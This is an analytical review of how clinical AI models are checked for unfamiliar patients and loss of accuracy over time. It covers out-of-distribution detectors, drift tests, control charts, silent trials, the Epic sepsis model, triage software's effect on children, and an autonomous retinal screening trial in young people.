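Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, tested whether detectors could flag X-rays of the wrong body part. They trained a model on 78,468 chest X-rays and mixed its test images with X-rays from three other collections, mostly of hands, arms and other body parts. A Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.982. A detector that uses the model's largest raw score, a method closely related to maximum softmax probability, reached only 0.726, so a weak detector can miss even images of the wrong body part.

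Wollek and colleagues' own method did best, at 0.999. They added non-chest images to the training data and taught the model to reject every label for them, including "no finding". The detector flags an image if no label scores above its threshold. Some of the non-chest training images came from one of the three test collections, which probably helped. With only everyday photographs as the non-chest images, the average was 0.913.

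One of the three collections contains only children's hand X-rays. It doesn't test whether a detector can recognize patients of an unfamiliar age, because an adult's hand would be just as out of place in a program built for chest X-rays.

Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a network on men's chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. For the unseen group, they added women's chest X-rays from the same collection.

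| Detector | Detection AUROC for women's films |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.570 |
| Ensemble | 0.583 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.722 |

Both studies used the Mahalanobis distance at a late layer of the network. It flagged films of the wrong body part almost perfectly but was nearly useless for flagging films of women. The networks and films differed between the studies, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

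The choice of layer made a big difference. A network's early layers respond to edges and textures and its late layers to whatever helps with the diagnosis, so features that distinguish women from men may become weaker in the later layers. Combining several layers raised the detection AUROC to as much as 0.780 in a second network. A hospital would have to choose layers before knowing what kind of unfamiliar patient to expect, but Anthony and Kamnitsas needed the women's films to find out which layers worked best, and a different layer was best for detecting pacemakers.

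Detectors would probably flag infants' films more easily than women's and have difficulty with teenagers' films. None of these imaging studies tested this directly by fitting a detector to adult chest X-rays and running it on children's, in narrow age bands. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a newer benchmark of 24 detectors on 14 datasets, covers tissue slides, endoscopy and MRI instead. Inácio and colleagues had suitable adult and child films, but they measured diagnostic accuracy, not detection. Their adults and children also came from different datasets, so a convincing test would need unfamiliar adults from the hospital that supplied the children's films.

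### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Hospitals want to know which predictions to distrust, but a novelty score measures only how much a patient differs from those in the training data. Ulmer and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted death in each group, so their results show how weakly novelty can track prediction quality. The table leaves out one type of model that predicted poorly even for familiar patients.

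| Unfamiliar group | Did the detectors pick it out? | AUROC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | Yes | 0.34–0.47 |
| Emergency admissions | Barely better than chance | 0.71–0.75 |
| Planned admissions | No | 0.86–0.88 |
| Patients from the other database | Yes, with the autoencoder | 0.84–0.91 |

For familiar patients, the models scored about 0.82 to 0.85. They ranked newborns worse than chance, tending to give higher predicted risks to babies who survived than to babies who died, so a flag would have been a useful warning. Few newborns die even in intensive care, so the newborn figures may depend on a small number of deaths. Patients from the other database also looked unfamiliar, but the models ranked them as well as the familiar ones. A hospital that withheld every flagged prediction would have lost good predictions for those patients.

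Among the groups that the detectors missed, the models ranked planned admissions no worse but emergencies noticeably worse. The emergencies are more worrying because the detectors did not flag them even though the ranking had worsened. Some of that loss may have come from a shortage of data, since emergencies made up 87% of the training patients and leaving them out removed most of the training examples.

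*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) offers a more controlled comparison, using ultrasound scans of fetuses. Wong, Christensen and colleagues tested warning systems for a model that identifies which part of the fetus a scan shows. They built detectors from models trained for that task and from models trained to identify the scanner, the type of image or the mother's weight group. They trained 160 models, one for each combination of four tasks, eight ways of measuring uncertainty and five random starts.

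The detectors based on the scanner model were best at spotting images from other hospitals. Wong and colleagues then let the body-part model decline the cases with the highest novelty scores and measured its accuracy on the rest, over a range of thresholds. In this test, the scanner-based detectors generally did worse than those based on the body-part model. Images from unfamiliar scanners are not always harder to identify than images from familiar ones. Wong and colleagues conclude that a hospital should choose one kind of detector for noticing changes in its incoming data and possibly another for deciding which cases to send to a clinician.

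Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, found a similar split in intensive-care records. Ensembles were best at assigning high uncertainty to wrong predictions but poor at flagging unfamiliar groups, which autoencoders did better. Meijerink and colleagues also warn about withholding uncertain predictions when the outcome is rare. Most patients survive, so a model can be very certain about them, and the uncertain cases include a large share of those who die. Withholding those predictions could improve the measured accuracy while leaving out the patients who most need a warning.

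Better detection can therefore bring little benefit. Suppose 50 infants and 50 teenagers arrive among 1,000 adults, and a model errs on 40% of the infants and 10% of everyone else. Detector A scores every child above every adult, so its detection AUROC is 1. Detector B does the same for infants but can't distinguish teenagers from adults, which lowers its AUROC to 0.75. Flagging all 100 children with detector A catches 25 errors, while flagging only the 50 infants with detector B catches 20. The extra 50 flags catch five more errors, no more than flagging 50 adults at random would. To show this, a benchmark would have to report the model's error rate among flagged and unflagged patients of each age, because the detection AUROC alone makes detector A look much better.

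## Studies of monitoring for unnoticed loss of performance

Monitoring uses data from many patients to find out whether a model has become less accurate since its developer tested it, whereas an OOD detector scores patients one at a time. Monitoring can therefore detect a change that would not be visible in any single case, such as a clinic's patients gradually becoming older. A hospital can compare recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones, estimate accuracy from the model's confidence in its predictions, or wait for confirmed outcomes and count the errors.

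| Approach | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests on inputs or outputs | Unlabelled data from earlier and recent patients | Concept shift in which the inputs stay the same |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | Labelled cases from the original patients, then only the model's outputs | Concept shift, and covariate shift that makes the confidence misleading |
| Control charts of outcomes | Confirmed outcomes for recent patients | Prevalence shift, if the chart follows sensitivity or AUROC, and a fall confined to a small group |

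### Testing whether the patients have changed

A drift test compares a sample of earlier patients with a sample of recent ones. For images, a network first turns each image into a list of numbers. One common measure of the difference between the samples is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

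The result is close to zero if both samples come from the same kind of patients. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the software repeatedly mixes the two samples, splits them at random and recalculates the MMD. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original value, the test reports a shift.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three drift tests on 130,486 retinal images. One used a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Another compared each of the monitored model's outputs separately. The third trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones and reported a shift if the classifier did better than chance. The classifier test worked best overall. The table shows how often it detected three simulated shifts when trained on 1,000 images from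 each group.

| New images compared | All images with other eye diseases | All images of lower quality | All images from women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 14% | 6% |
| 50 | 97% | 47% | 4% |
| 100 | 100% | 81% | 8% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 4% |

A test of this kind gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, so the last column shows no real detection. With 30,000 training images, the rate for women rose to 79%. Missing that shift would have done little harm, because the monitored model, which screened for diabetic eye damage, had a sensitivity of 66% in both sexes. Its sensitivity varied much more by ethnicity, from 50% to 79%.

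These shifts were very strong because every new image came from the chosen group. A real hospital's patients usually change more gradually, and weaker shifts were harder to detect. Koch and colleagues did not simulate a shift in patient age.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested methods for detecting changes in the mix of patients, using 239,235 chest X-rays of adults from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. In each experiment, they compared 4,000 ordinary films with another 4,000, of which they drew between 5% and 50% from a single group of patients. Their most sensitive test combined features of the image with the outputs of a model for 14 findings. It detected the change when they drew 5% of the second sample from patients aged 18–35, but needed 30% for patients aged 65 and over.

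Kore and colleagues could not explain this difference, but part of it is probably arithmetic. Patients aged 18–35 made up 6% of the population, so the 5% addition nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. Patients aged 65 and over already made up 62%, and the 30% addition raised their share only to about 73%. Even so, the test detected the shift toward older patients only when their share rose by 11 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for younger ones. A hospital whose patients are growing older could therefore get a later warning than one whose patients are growing younger.

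Detection also depended on sample size. When Kore and colleagues added films of men instead, the test detected a 40% addition with 4,000 films in each sample but never detected the change with 500. A hospital that takes 100 chest films a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

The model's AUROC hardly changed in most of these experiments or when COVID-19 arrived, although the drift test detected the pandemic after a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, but their results also show that drift doesn't reliably indicate lost performance. They suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to pay experts to label new cases, which seems sensible because the drift test can't measure accuracy.

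Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used similar tests on health records. They trained a model to predict death within two weeks, using data from 143,049 adult patients at seven hospitals in Toronto, and ran MMD on the model's outputs. Among patients under 65, the shift grew as age fell. This would be expected even from an accurate model, because younger patients are less likely to die and should get lower scores.

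Subasri and colleagues had to look at outcomes to find out whether a shift did harm. When they moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 in patients aged 65 or over and rose by 0.07 in younger patients. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends heavily on how many alarms are correct, fell by 0.26 in the younger patients, so whether the model got better or worse for them depends on the measure. Deaths are probably rarer among younger patients in academic hospitals, which could lower the second measure even if the model ranks patients by risk just as well.

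They also tested a system that retrained the model whenever the drift test raised an alarm. They report that during the pandemic its AUROC was 0.44 higher than an unchanged model's. The 0.44 may be a misprint. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, but it scored 0.75 to 0.87 in the diagnosis groups they list.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks on chest X-rays whether a feeding tube is in the right place. The researchers trained the model on patients aged 62–76, then tested two sudden switches, one to patients aged 16–62 and one to patients aged 76 or over. Their drift test flagged both changes, and the model's AUROC fell after both, so drift did coincide with harm here. However, such abrupt and complete switches are much easier to detect than the ageing of a population.

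### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The second approach treats the highest probability a model assigns to any outcome as its confidence. If a model is well calibrated and its average confidence over 1,000 patients is 85%, it should be right for about 850 of them.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first use labelled patients to correct the confidence. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes two common corrections. The first subtracts the overconfidence. If a model averages 95% confidence on test adults but is right for only 90% of them, developers subtract 5 points, so an average confidence of 92% on new patients gives an estimated accuracy of 87%. The second finds the confidence level that the model exceeds for 90% of the test adults, to match its accuracy on them. If the model exceeds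 that level for only 80% of new patients, its estimated accuracy is 80%.

Calibrated probabilities can also give an estimate of sensitivity. Suppose a model flags 10 of 100 patients, and the average predicted probability of disease is 80% for those 10 and 2% for the other 90. The expected number of ill patients is 8 among the flagged and 1.8 among the rest, so the estimated sensitivity is 8 / 9.8, or 82%.

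Li and colleagues improved these methods by correcting the model's confidence separately for each possible answer, because models are often overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. They tested this on 197 shifts in three classification tasks, one on skin lesions and two on everyday photographs. The average error in estimated accuracy fell from 6.6 percentage points to 5.8, and the error in estimated sensitivity fell from 20.4 points to 15.0. A monitor with an error of 15 points might detect a collapse in one age group if a hospital ran it on that group alone, but it would be useless for detecting a small fall in overall sensitivity. The shifts also came mainly from differences in how the images were taken, so the errors could be larger when the patients' ages change.

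This approach fails under concept shift. Suppose an adult-trained model flags 100 healthy newborns for an enlarged heart, with an average probability of 90%. The method would estimate that 90 of the alarms are correct, although none are. Covariate shift can also make its estimates wrong because, as *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) explains, a model calibrated on one population is often poorly calibrated on another. Reweighting can't correct this for newborns, because an adult hospital has no similar patients to give more weight to.

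### Charting confirmed outcomes

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can count the model's errors directly. Sensitivity will vary from month to month even if nothing is wrong, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts to separate this ordinary variation from a real change. Factories have long used these charts to check their products.

One widely used version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. It adds up shortfalls over time, so several slightly bad months can trigger an alarm that no single month would. For a fall in sensitivity, the rule is:

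S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + μ − m_i − k), with an alarm when S_i > h

Here m_i is the sensitivity in batch i, and μ is its expected value. The allowance k makes the chart ignore small shortfalls, and h is the threshold. The total starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of good months can't offset a later decline.

Suppose each batch contains 100 patients with the disease and the expected sensitivity is 90%. The standard deviation of the measured sensitivity from batch to batch is then 3 points. A common choice is to set k at half the standard deviation (1.5 points) and h at four times it (12 points). If sensitivity drops to 84%, each batch adds 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 points on average, so the total passes 12 at about the third batch. A higher h would mean fewer false alarms but slower detection.

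Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, tested a chart of this kind on a change in patients' ages. They trained a model on 217,672 mammograms from Emory University in the United States. Its sensitivity was 68% overall but fell with age, to 51% in white patients aged 80 or over. They then simulated 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms each, raising the share of patients aged 80 or over from about 5% to about 35% from batch 101 on. The chart raised the alarm soon after the change, with a few false alarms before it.

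An overnight rise from 5% to 35% is far more sudden than is likely in a screening programme, but in further simulations even a slight increase in this age group lowered sensitivity quickly. In this dataset, AUROC rose with age while sensitivity fell, so a chart tracking AUROC might have stayed flat or even improved while the model missed more disease.

CUSUM charts can also track a model's inputs, which doesn't require outcome data. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues tested this at the FDA in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024). They simulated a clinic that takes 100 chest X-rays a day and charted how closely each day's films resembled the adult films in the training data. From day 31, 3–5% of the films came from children. The chart flagged the change within a day, but it had also raised false alarms before the change.

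This is the closest any of these studies comes to an adult hospital starting to treat a few children, but it may not show that the chart responded to age. The children's films came from a different collection than the adult ones. When Zamzmi and colleagues ran the same method on single films, it flagged 85.4% of the children's films and 85.2% of the films from PadChest, which come mostly from adults. The method may thus have been reacting to the hospital or the equipment. Zamzmi and colleagues caution that it can't identify the cause of a drift.

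### A fall that the average hides

A chart of confirmed outcomes can still miss a serious failure in children if it combines all ages. Suppose 4% of the patients with a disease are children, the same as their share of imaging examinations in the US health systems mentioned earlier. A model detects 90% of cases at every age, and then its sensitivity in children falls to 50%. Its overall sensitivity is now:

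0.96 × 90% + 0.04 × 50% = 88.4%

The model misses half of the ill children, but its overall sensitivity has dropped by only 1.6 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small takes about 2,300 patients with the disease, if the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

A separate test on children needs far fewer patients than the overall test. The hospital can raise an alarm if the model detects the disease in five or fewer of eight ill children. This would happen 3.8% of the time if the model's sensitivity were still 90%, and 85.5% of the time if it had fallen to 50%. Eight ill children correspond to about 200 patients with the disease across all ages. A hospital that sees ten such patients a week would wait about 20 weeks for the result, compared with more than four years for the overall test.

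CUSUM charts show the same contrast. With the settings above, a chart for all ages would take about 24 batches on average to detect the overall fall, or 2,400 patients with the disease. In a chart for children alone, each batch contains only four children with the disease, so the standard deviation is 15 points, k is 7.5 and h is 60. The fall in sensitivity to 50% adds 32.5 points per batch, which passes 60 at about the second batch. But false alarms would be more frequent than on the chart for all ages, because a single missed child lowers a batch's sensitivity by 25 points.

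Eight children are enough only because the fall is so large. If sensitivity in children dropped from 90% to 80%, the hospital would need about 70 ill children to detect it, which means about 1,750 patients of all ages with the disease. Narrow age bands also take longer to fill. If a quarter of the ill children are under two, finding eight that young would take about 800 patients with the disease, or a year and a half at ten a week. For rare diseases, several hospitals would have to pool their results.

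A hospital that labels films specifically for monitoring can avoid some of this delay by choosing which ones to label. If 4% of its films come from children and 10% of those show the disease, it would have to label about 2,000 randomly chosen films to find eight ill children, but only about 80 if it labelled only children's films.

Averages also hide differences among adults. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used 223,228 chest X-rays to train and test a model that detects an enlarged heart, with a tenth of them used for testing. Sensitivity was 47% overall, 51% in patients aged up to 60 and 45% in older patients. Specificity was also lower in the older group (92% compared with 95%), so a different cut-off for older patients would not fix both problems. Sensitivity was low in both groups, and the "over 60" group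 is broad enough to hide a larger fall among the very old.

Some newer tools routinely report results separately by age. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software that records every input and output and gives each model a label showing its accuracy and calibration by age. The number of patients in each age group limits how precise these figures can be.

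### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Outcomes often arrive too late for prompt monitoring. The Toronto model predicts death within two weeks, so its errors take at least that long to appear. Subasri and colleagues got their best retraining results with data from the previous 60 days, a period they chose partly to allow for such delays. Cancer can take years to appear after a scan that missed it. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* argues that control charts are poorly suited to breast cancer detection for this reason, and proposes comparing the model's scores with a reference distribution instead. This is a drift test, so it can't detect concept shift that leaves the scores unchanged.

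Kundu and colleagues avoided the delay by using radiologists' ratings of suspicion as the correct answer, but a cancer that both the radiologist and the model missed would then count as a correct negative.

Missing outcomes can make a failing model look good. Suppose 100 children have a disease and the model flags 50 of them. Doctors order a confirmatory scan for every flagged child and diagnose all 50. Of the 50 it missed, only five return to the same hospital and get a diagnosis. The hospital then has records of 55 ill children, 50 of whom the model flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 91% when it is actually 50%. To discover this, the hospital would have to scan some unflagged children or collect diagnoses from other hospitals.

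Successful treatment creates the opposite error, because it can prevent the event that the model predicted. Suppose 50 children on a ward would become dangerously ill without early treatment. An alert system flags 40 of them, along with 60 other children, so its sensitivity is 80% and its PPV is 40%. Doctors treat all the flagged children and prevent half of the 40 emergencies. The records now show 20 emergencies among the flagged children and 10 among the rest, so sensitivity appears to be 67% and PPV 20%, although the model hasn't changed. More effective treatment would lower both figures further. A model retrained on these records would assign too low a risk to children like those flagged.

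Running the model silently for a period, with its output hidden from doctors, gives a baseline unaffected by its alerts. The PACS-AI platform requires this step before a model's results are shown to doctors. After that, the hospital has to record which patients received treatment because of an alert. Even with these records, estimating what would have happened to those patients without the alert depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The problem is smaller for software that finds disease already visible on an X-ray, since later treatment doesn't change the image.

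*TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends watching for changes in inputs, predicted risks and confidence while outcomes are missing, and regularly testing the model on newly labelled patients. Only the tests can reveal a pure concept shift.

### False alarms from watching many groups

Monitoring ten age groups separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the groups are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round of testing is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A hospital that tests monthly should expect about six false alarms a year, and staff who investigate them may take later alarms less seriously.

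The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten groups, each test may have a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%. In the example above, the hospital would then need 12 ill children instead of eight, or about 300 patients with the disease. That is still far fewer than the 2,300 needed to notice the fall in the overall average, so separate monitoring is still worthwhile with the correction. The correction requires more additional patients when there are many tests or the changes are small. Koch and colleagues suspect that the correction partly explains why comparing the model's outputs one by one worked less well than their classifier test.

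The correction for ten groups also covers only one round of testing. For charts that run continuously, researchers instead report the average number of batches before a false alarm and the delay before a true alarm. With the CUSUM settings above, the chart for all ages would raise a false alarm about once every 340 batches. *KAISEN* (2026) charts differences in performance between patient groups and reports both measures, but describes the work as an initial probe that is far from a validated clinical tool.

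A hospital can limit the number of tests by choosing a few age bands in advance, based on where it expects the model to fail. Bissoto and colleagues instead let software find the groups. It sorted the test films into 15 clusters, in which sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%, a much wider range than in groups defined by age, sex or other recorded details. But the software used the model's predictions to form the clusters. One cluster consisted almost entirely of films the model had flagged, so its sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 2% were nearly guaranteed. The clusters mostly reflected how the films were taken, and several had no clear explanation, which makes them hard to act on. For age, which hospitals nearly always record, fixed bands are easier to interpret.

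## Observations of systems in clinical use

Monitoring starts once a hospital has switched a model on. A silent trial takes place before that, with the model's output hidden from doctors. Unlike a test on old records, it uses data in the form the hospital's equipment currently produces.

### A silent trial at a children's hospital

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some of these kidneys recover on their own, and the model estimates the chance that a child will need surgery for a blockage. An accurate estimate could spare infants some invasive tests, which can involve catheters and radiation.

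The team developed the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and chose a cut-off intended to give 90% sensitivity. From August to December 2020, they ran it silently on 523 scans from 150 children.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial, with age and side of the body as inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
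| Same trial, images re-saved in the original format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Same trial, with both changes | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model, images only | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The confidence interval for its AUROC was 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests it gave nearly every image the same score. A surgeon who saw one plausible percentage at a time might have needed several patients to notice the problem.

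The model's main problem in the silent trial was the format of the image files. The original images were JPEGs, a format that discards fine detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUROC to 0.84 without any information about age. The children in the trial were also younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61 weeks in the original data, a statistically significant difference. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the affected kidney hardly helped.

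Once the format was right, adding age and side raised the AUROC by only 0.01, and in the second silent trial the model did about as well without them. The paper's abstract could easily give a different impression, because it lists the shift in age first among the problems the team corrected. The case is a warning for anyone investigating a failure in children, since a real difference in age can coincide with an unrelated fault.

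Fixing the format restored the model's ranking but not its operating point. Its specificity was 26%, so it would still have flagged about three-quarters of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. Retraining on both sets of scans raised specificity to 52% in the second trial, still below the original 69%. The original figures may have been too high, because Kwong and colleagues treated repeat scans of the same child as separate samples, and the random split could have put scans of the same kidneys in both the training and test sets.

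The trial provides little evidence of how accuracy varies with age. The researchers checked the final model by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code, but not by age. Even if they had, they could hardly have measured sensitivity in older children, because only three of the 75 obstructed kidneys in the second trial came from children known to be two or older.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have also started using models without such a trial. The records company Epic supplies a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes the first version as a form of logistic regression that uses laboratory results, medication, radiology data and demographic details.

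In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the test used 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About seven in eight alerts were false. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not already received timely antibiotics, so the alerts could have helped at most 7% of patients with sepsis.

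Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. Part of the gap between claimed and measured accuracy comes from the definition of sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

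Later tests gave widely varying results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, meaning that chance explains almost none of the variation between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across validations, so a model that was useful at one hospital could have been no better than guessing at another.

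These figures describe the first version and are now mainly of historical interest. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, where the model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. That looks like a large improvement, although the hospitals differ from those in the earlier tests. The positive predictive value was still low, and the number of alerts was still high.

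None of these headline results are reported separately for old or very old patients. The closest evidence is from the University of Michigan. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Older people more often have cancer and several illnesses, so the model may well have done worse for them. But this comparison can't establish that, because the errors in those hospitals could have been concentrated in younger patients.

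Results by age could also depend on how researchers summarize each patient's scores. Many validations use the highest score during the stay. Older people tend to stay longer, which gives the model more chances to produce a false alarm. A fair comparison between age groups would have to account for length of stay.

Sepsis models built for children avoid the shift from adult to pediatric patients, but hospitals still have to check them. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) independently evaluated one such model in two emergency departments of a children's health system, using data from January 2021 to April 2024. A high score triggered an alert that interrupted the nurse and prompted clinicians to meet and discuss the child. Because these alerts can change treatment, records made after an alert are a poor substitute for a silent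 trial.

### Triage software and the reading list

A sepsis alert concerns the patient whose data the model analyzed, but triage software for scans can also affect patients whose scans it never analyzes, because moving one scan up a radiologist's list moves others down.

The American College of Radiology memorandum *Triage algorithms for medical imaging pose a safety risk to children*, published by a working group on 8 September 2022, points out that the FDA had cleared every such product only for adults and calls the software an "immediate threat to pediatric patient care". Marla Sammer, the group's chair, explained the concern in two articles that year. One of them, *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (Sammer, 2022), describes two ways the software could harm children. A hospital might use it on children, though nobody designed it for them, or use it only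 on adults and delay care for children.

The second route doesn't require a software error. Suppose a radiologist reads one head scan every ten minutes, and the scan of a child with bleeding in the brain is fourth in line. The radiologist would reach it after 30 minutes. If the software moves three adults' scans from behind the child's to the front, the child waits an hour. If some of those adults are false alarms, the child has waited behind people with no bleeding. A children's hospital that treats no adults doesn't have this problem, but Sammer cites a study in which just over a quarter of children's CT scans took place in children's hospitals.

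Staff can also misread the absence of a warning. Sammer (2022), in *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, relays anecdotes from hospitals that ran triage software only on adults. In at least two cases, people saw no flag on a child's scan and assumed that the software had checked it and found nothing. These accounts are second-hand and don't say whether any child was harmed, but they describe a mistake in actual use, and such reports are rare in this literature.

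The memorandum warns of a plausible mechanism but does not report how many children were harmed. Sammer wrote that the effect on children was not yet known, and the illustrations on the American College of Radiology's *Image IntelliGently* page are simulated workflows. The College advises hospitals that use triage software only for adults to check whether children's scans now take longer to be read. A hospital could use the times already stored in its imaging system to compare children's waits before and after it switched the software on. It would need to separate urgent scans from routine ones, since a long wait for a routine scan could hide a dangerous delay for an urgent one, or the reverse.

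One triage product for adults was tested in children too late to be included in Laborie and colleagues' review. *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which Cavallo, Sammer and colleagues ran Aidoc's software for detecting bleeding in the brain on 1,996 head scans of patients aged 6 to 17. Sensitivity was 94.2%, specificity 94.7% and positive predictive value 62.5%. These percentages imply that about 170 scans showed bleeding, and that the software missed about ten of them and raised nearly 100 false alarms.

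This is a good result for an adult-trained model, and it weakens the case for keeping all children out of such software. But the study was retrospective, so it didn't measure whether anyone got a faster diagnosis. It also left out children under six, including the infants and toddlers for whom adult imaging models have done worst. If hospitals extended triage to everyone aged six and over, the software could move any patient up the queue except the youngest, who could then have to wait behind slightly more people. Hall quotes Sammer raising this question about the patients left out.

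### A randomised trial of automatic eye examinations

The most favourable evidence comes from diabetes care. High blood sugar can damage the retina, so young people with diabetes need regular eye examinations to catch the damage early. Many don't get them, partly because they require another appointment and journey.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which tested whether software could close this gap. The software, IDx-DR, is autonomous, meaning it gives a diagnosis from photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them. The FDA authorised it for adults in 2018, and its label doesn't cover anyone under 22.

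The researchers recruited 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two sites of a children's diabetes centre in Baltimore. They randomly assigned 81 to an immediate examination at the clinic with the software, which took five to ten minutes. The other 83 received a referral to an eye specialist, with a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. The main outcome was whether the participant completed an eye examination within six months.

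All 81 people in the software group completed the eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group, after the researchers excluded one person who had joined another eye study. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it partly reflects the design, since the software group had the examination on the spot and the referral group had to make a separate trip. Removing that trip was the point of the intervention. The 100% therefore measures convenience, and doesn't show that the software was accurate or that it saved anyone's sight.

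The second outcome, whether participants saw an eye specialist, is harder to interpret. The software reported disease in 25 participants, and 16 of them (64%) then saw a specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% of the referral group, but the two groups aren't alike, because the 25 had just heard that they might have eye disease. Counting everyone in each arm, 20% of the software group and 22% of the referral group saw a specialist. The software therefore changed which young people saw a specialist but didn't increase the share who did.

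That change was probably worthwhile. A retina specialist checked all the photographs, and the software's estimated sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 78.9%. With 25 positive results, these figures imply that ten participants had disease and 15 of the results were false positives. None of the 18 people examined in the referral group had disease. If disease was as common in that group as in the software group, about ten people in it had disease that nobody found during the trial.

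Ten cases are too few to establish how often the software misses disease. Detecting all ten is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as about 69%, and an earlier study of young people by the same group found 85.7%. The specificity results are more informative, at 79% in both studies of young people and 91% in the main adult trial. This suggests that false alarms are roughly twice as common in young people without the disease as in adults without it. In screening, some unnecessary specialist visits may be acceptable if the software reaches people who would otherwise not have been examined.

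The results don't extend to small children, because the average age was 15. Some participants had encountered the software in the earlier study, which may have made them more willing to take part. At least one author is affiliated with the software's maker. The specialist's check of every photograph protected the participants, but a clinic without this check would have one fewer chance to catch a missed case. A follow-on study, ACCESS2, could provide more cases. It recruited until April 2025, according to *Neuroretinal Layer Thinning on OCT Imaging and Hemoglobin A1c in Youth*.

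### Local checks and incident reports

ACCESS had a protocol, a safety board and a specialist reading every image. A hospital that buys a system in the ordinary way has such safeguards only if it arranges them itself. The 2026 validation of Epic's second version states that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and it recommends local testing. The statement doesn't give a percentage, and a hospital that did run a test could still have pooled patients of all ages. A survey would therefore need to ask whether hospitals validate their models, whether they looked at each age group, and how many ill patients each group contained.

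Incident reports are no better suited to the question. The FDA's standard form for reporting a problem with a device has a space for the patient's age, but not for the ages of the patients in the software's training data. A reader would have to look those up, and the audits of device summaries showed that they are often unavailable. The form is even less suited to the triage problem. If a child waits too long because software moved three adults ahead, staff would have little reason to name the software in a report, since it worked as intended and never processed the child's scan.

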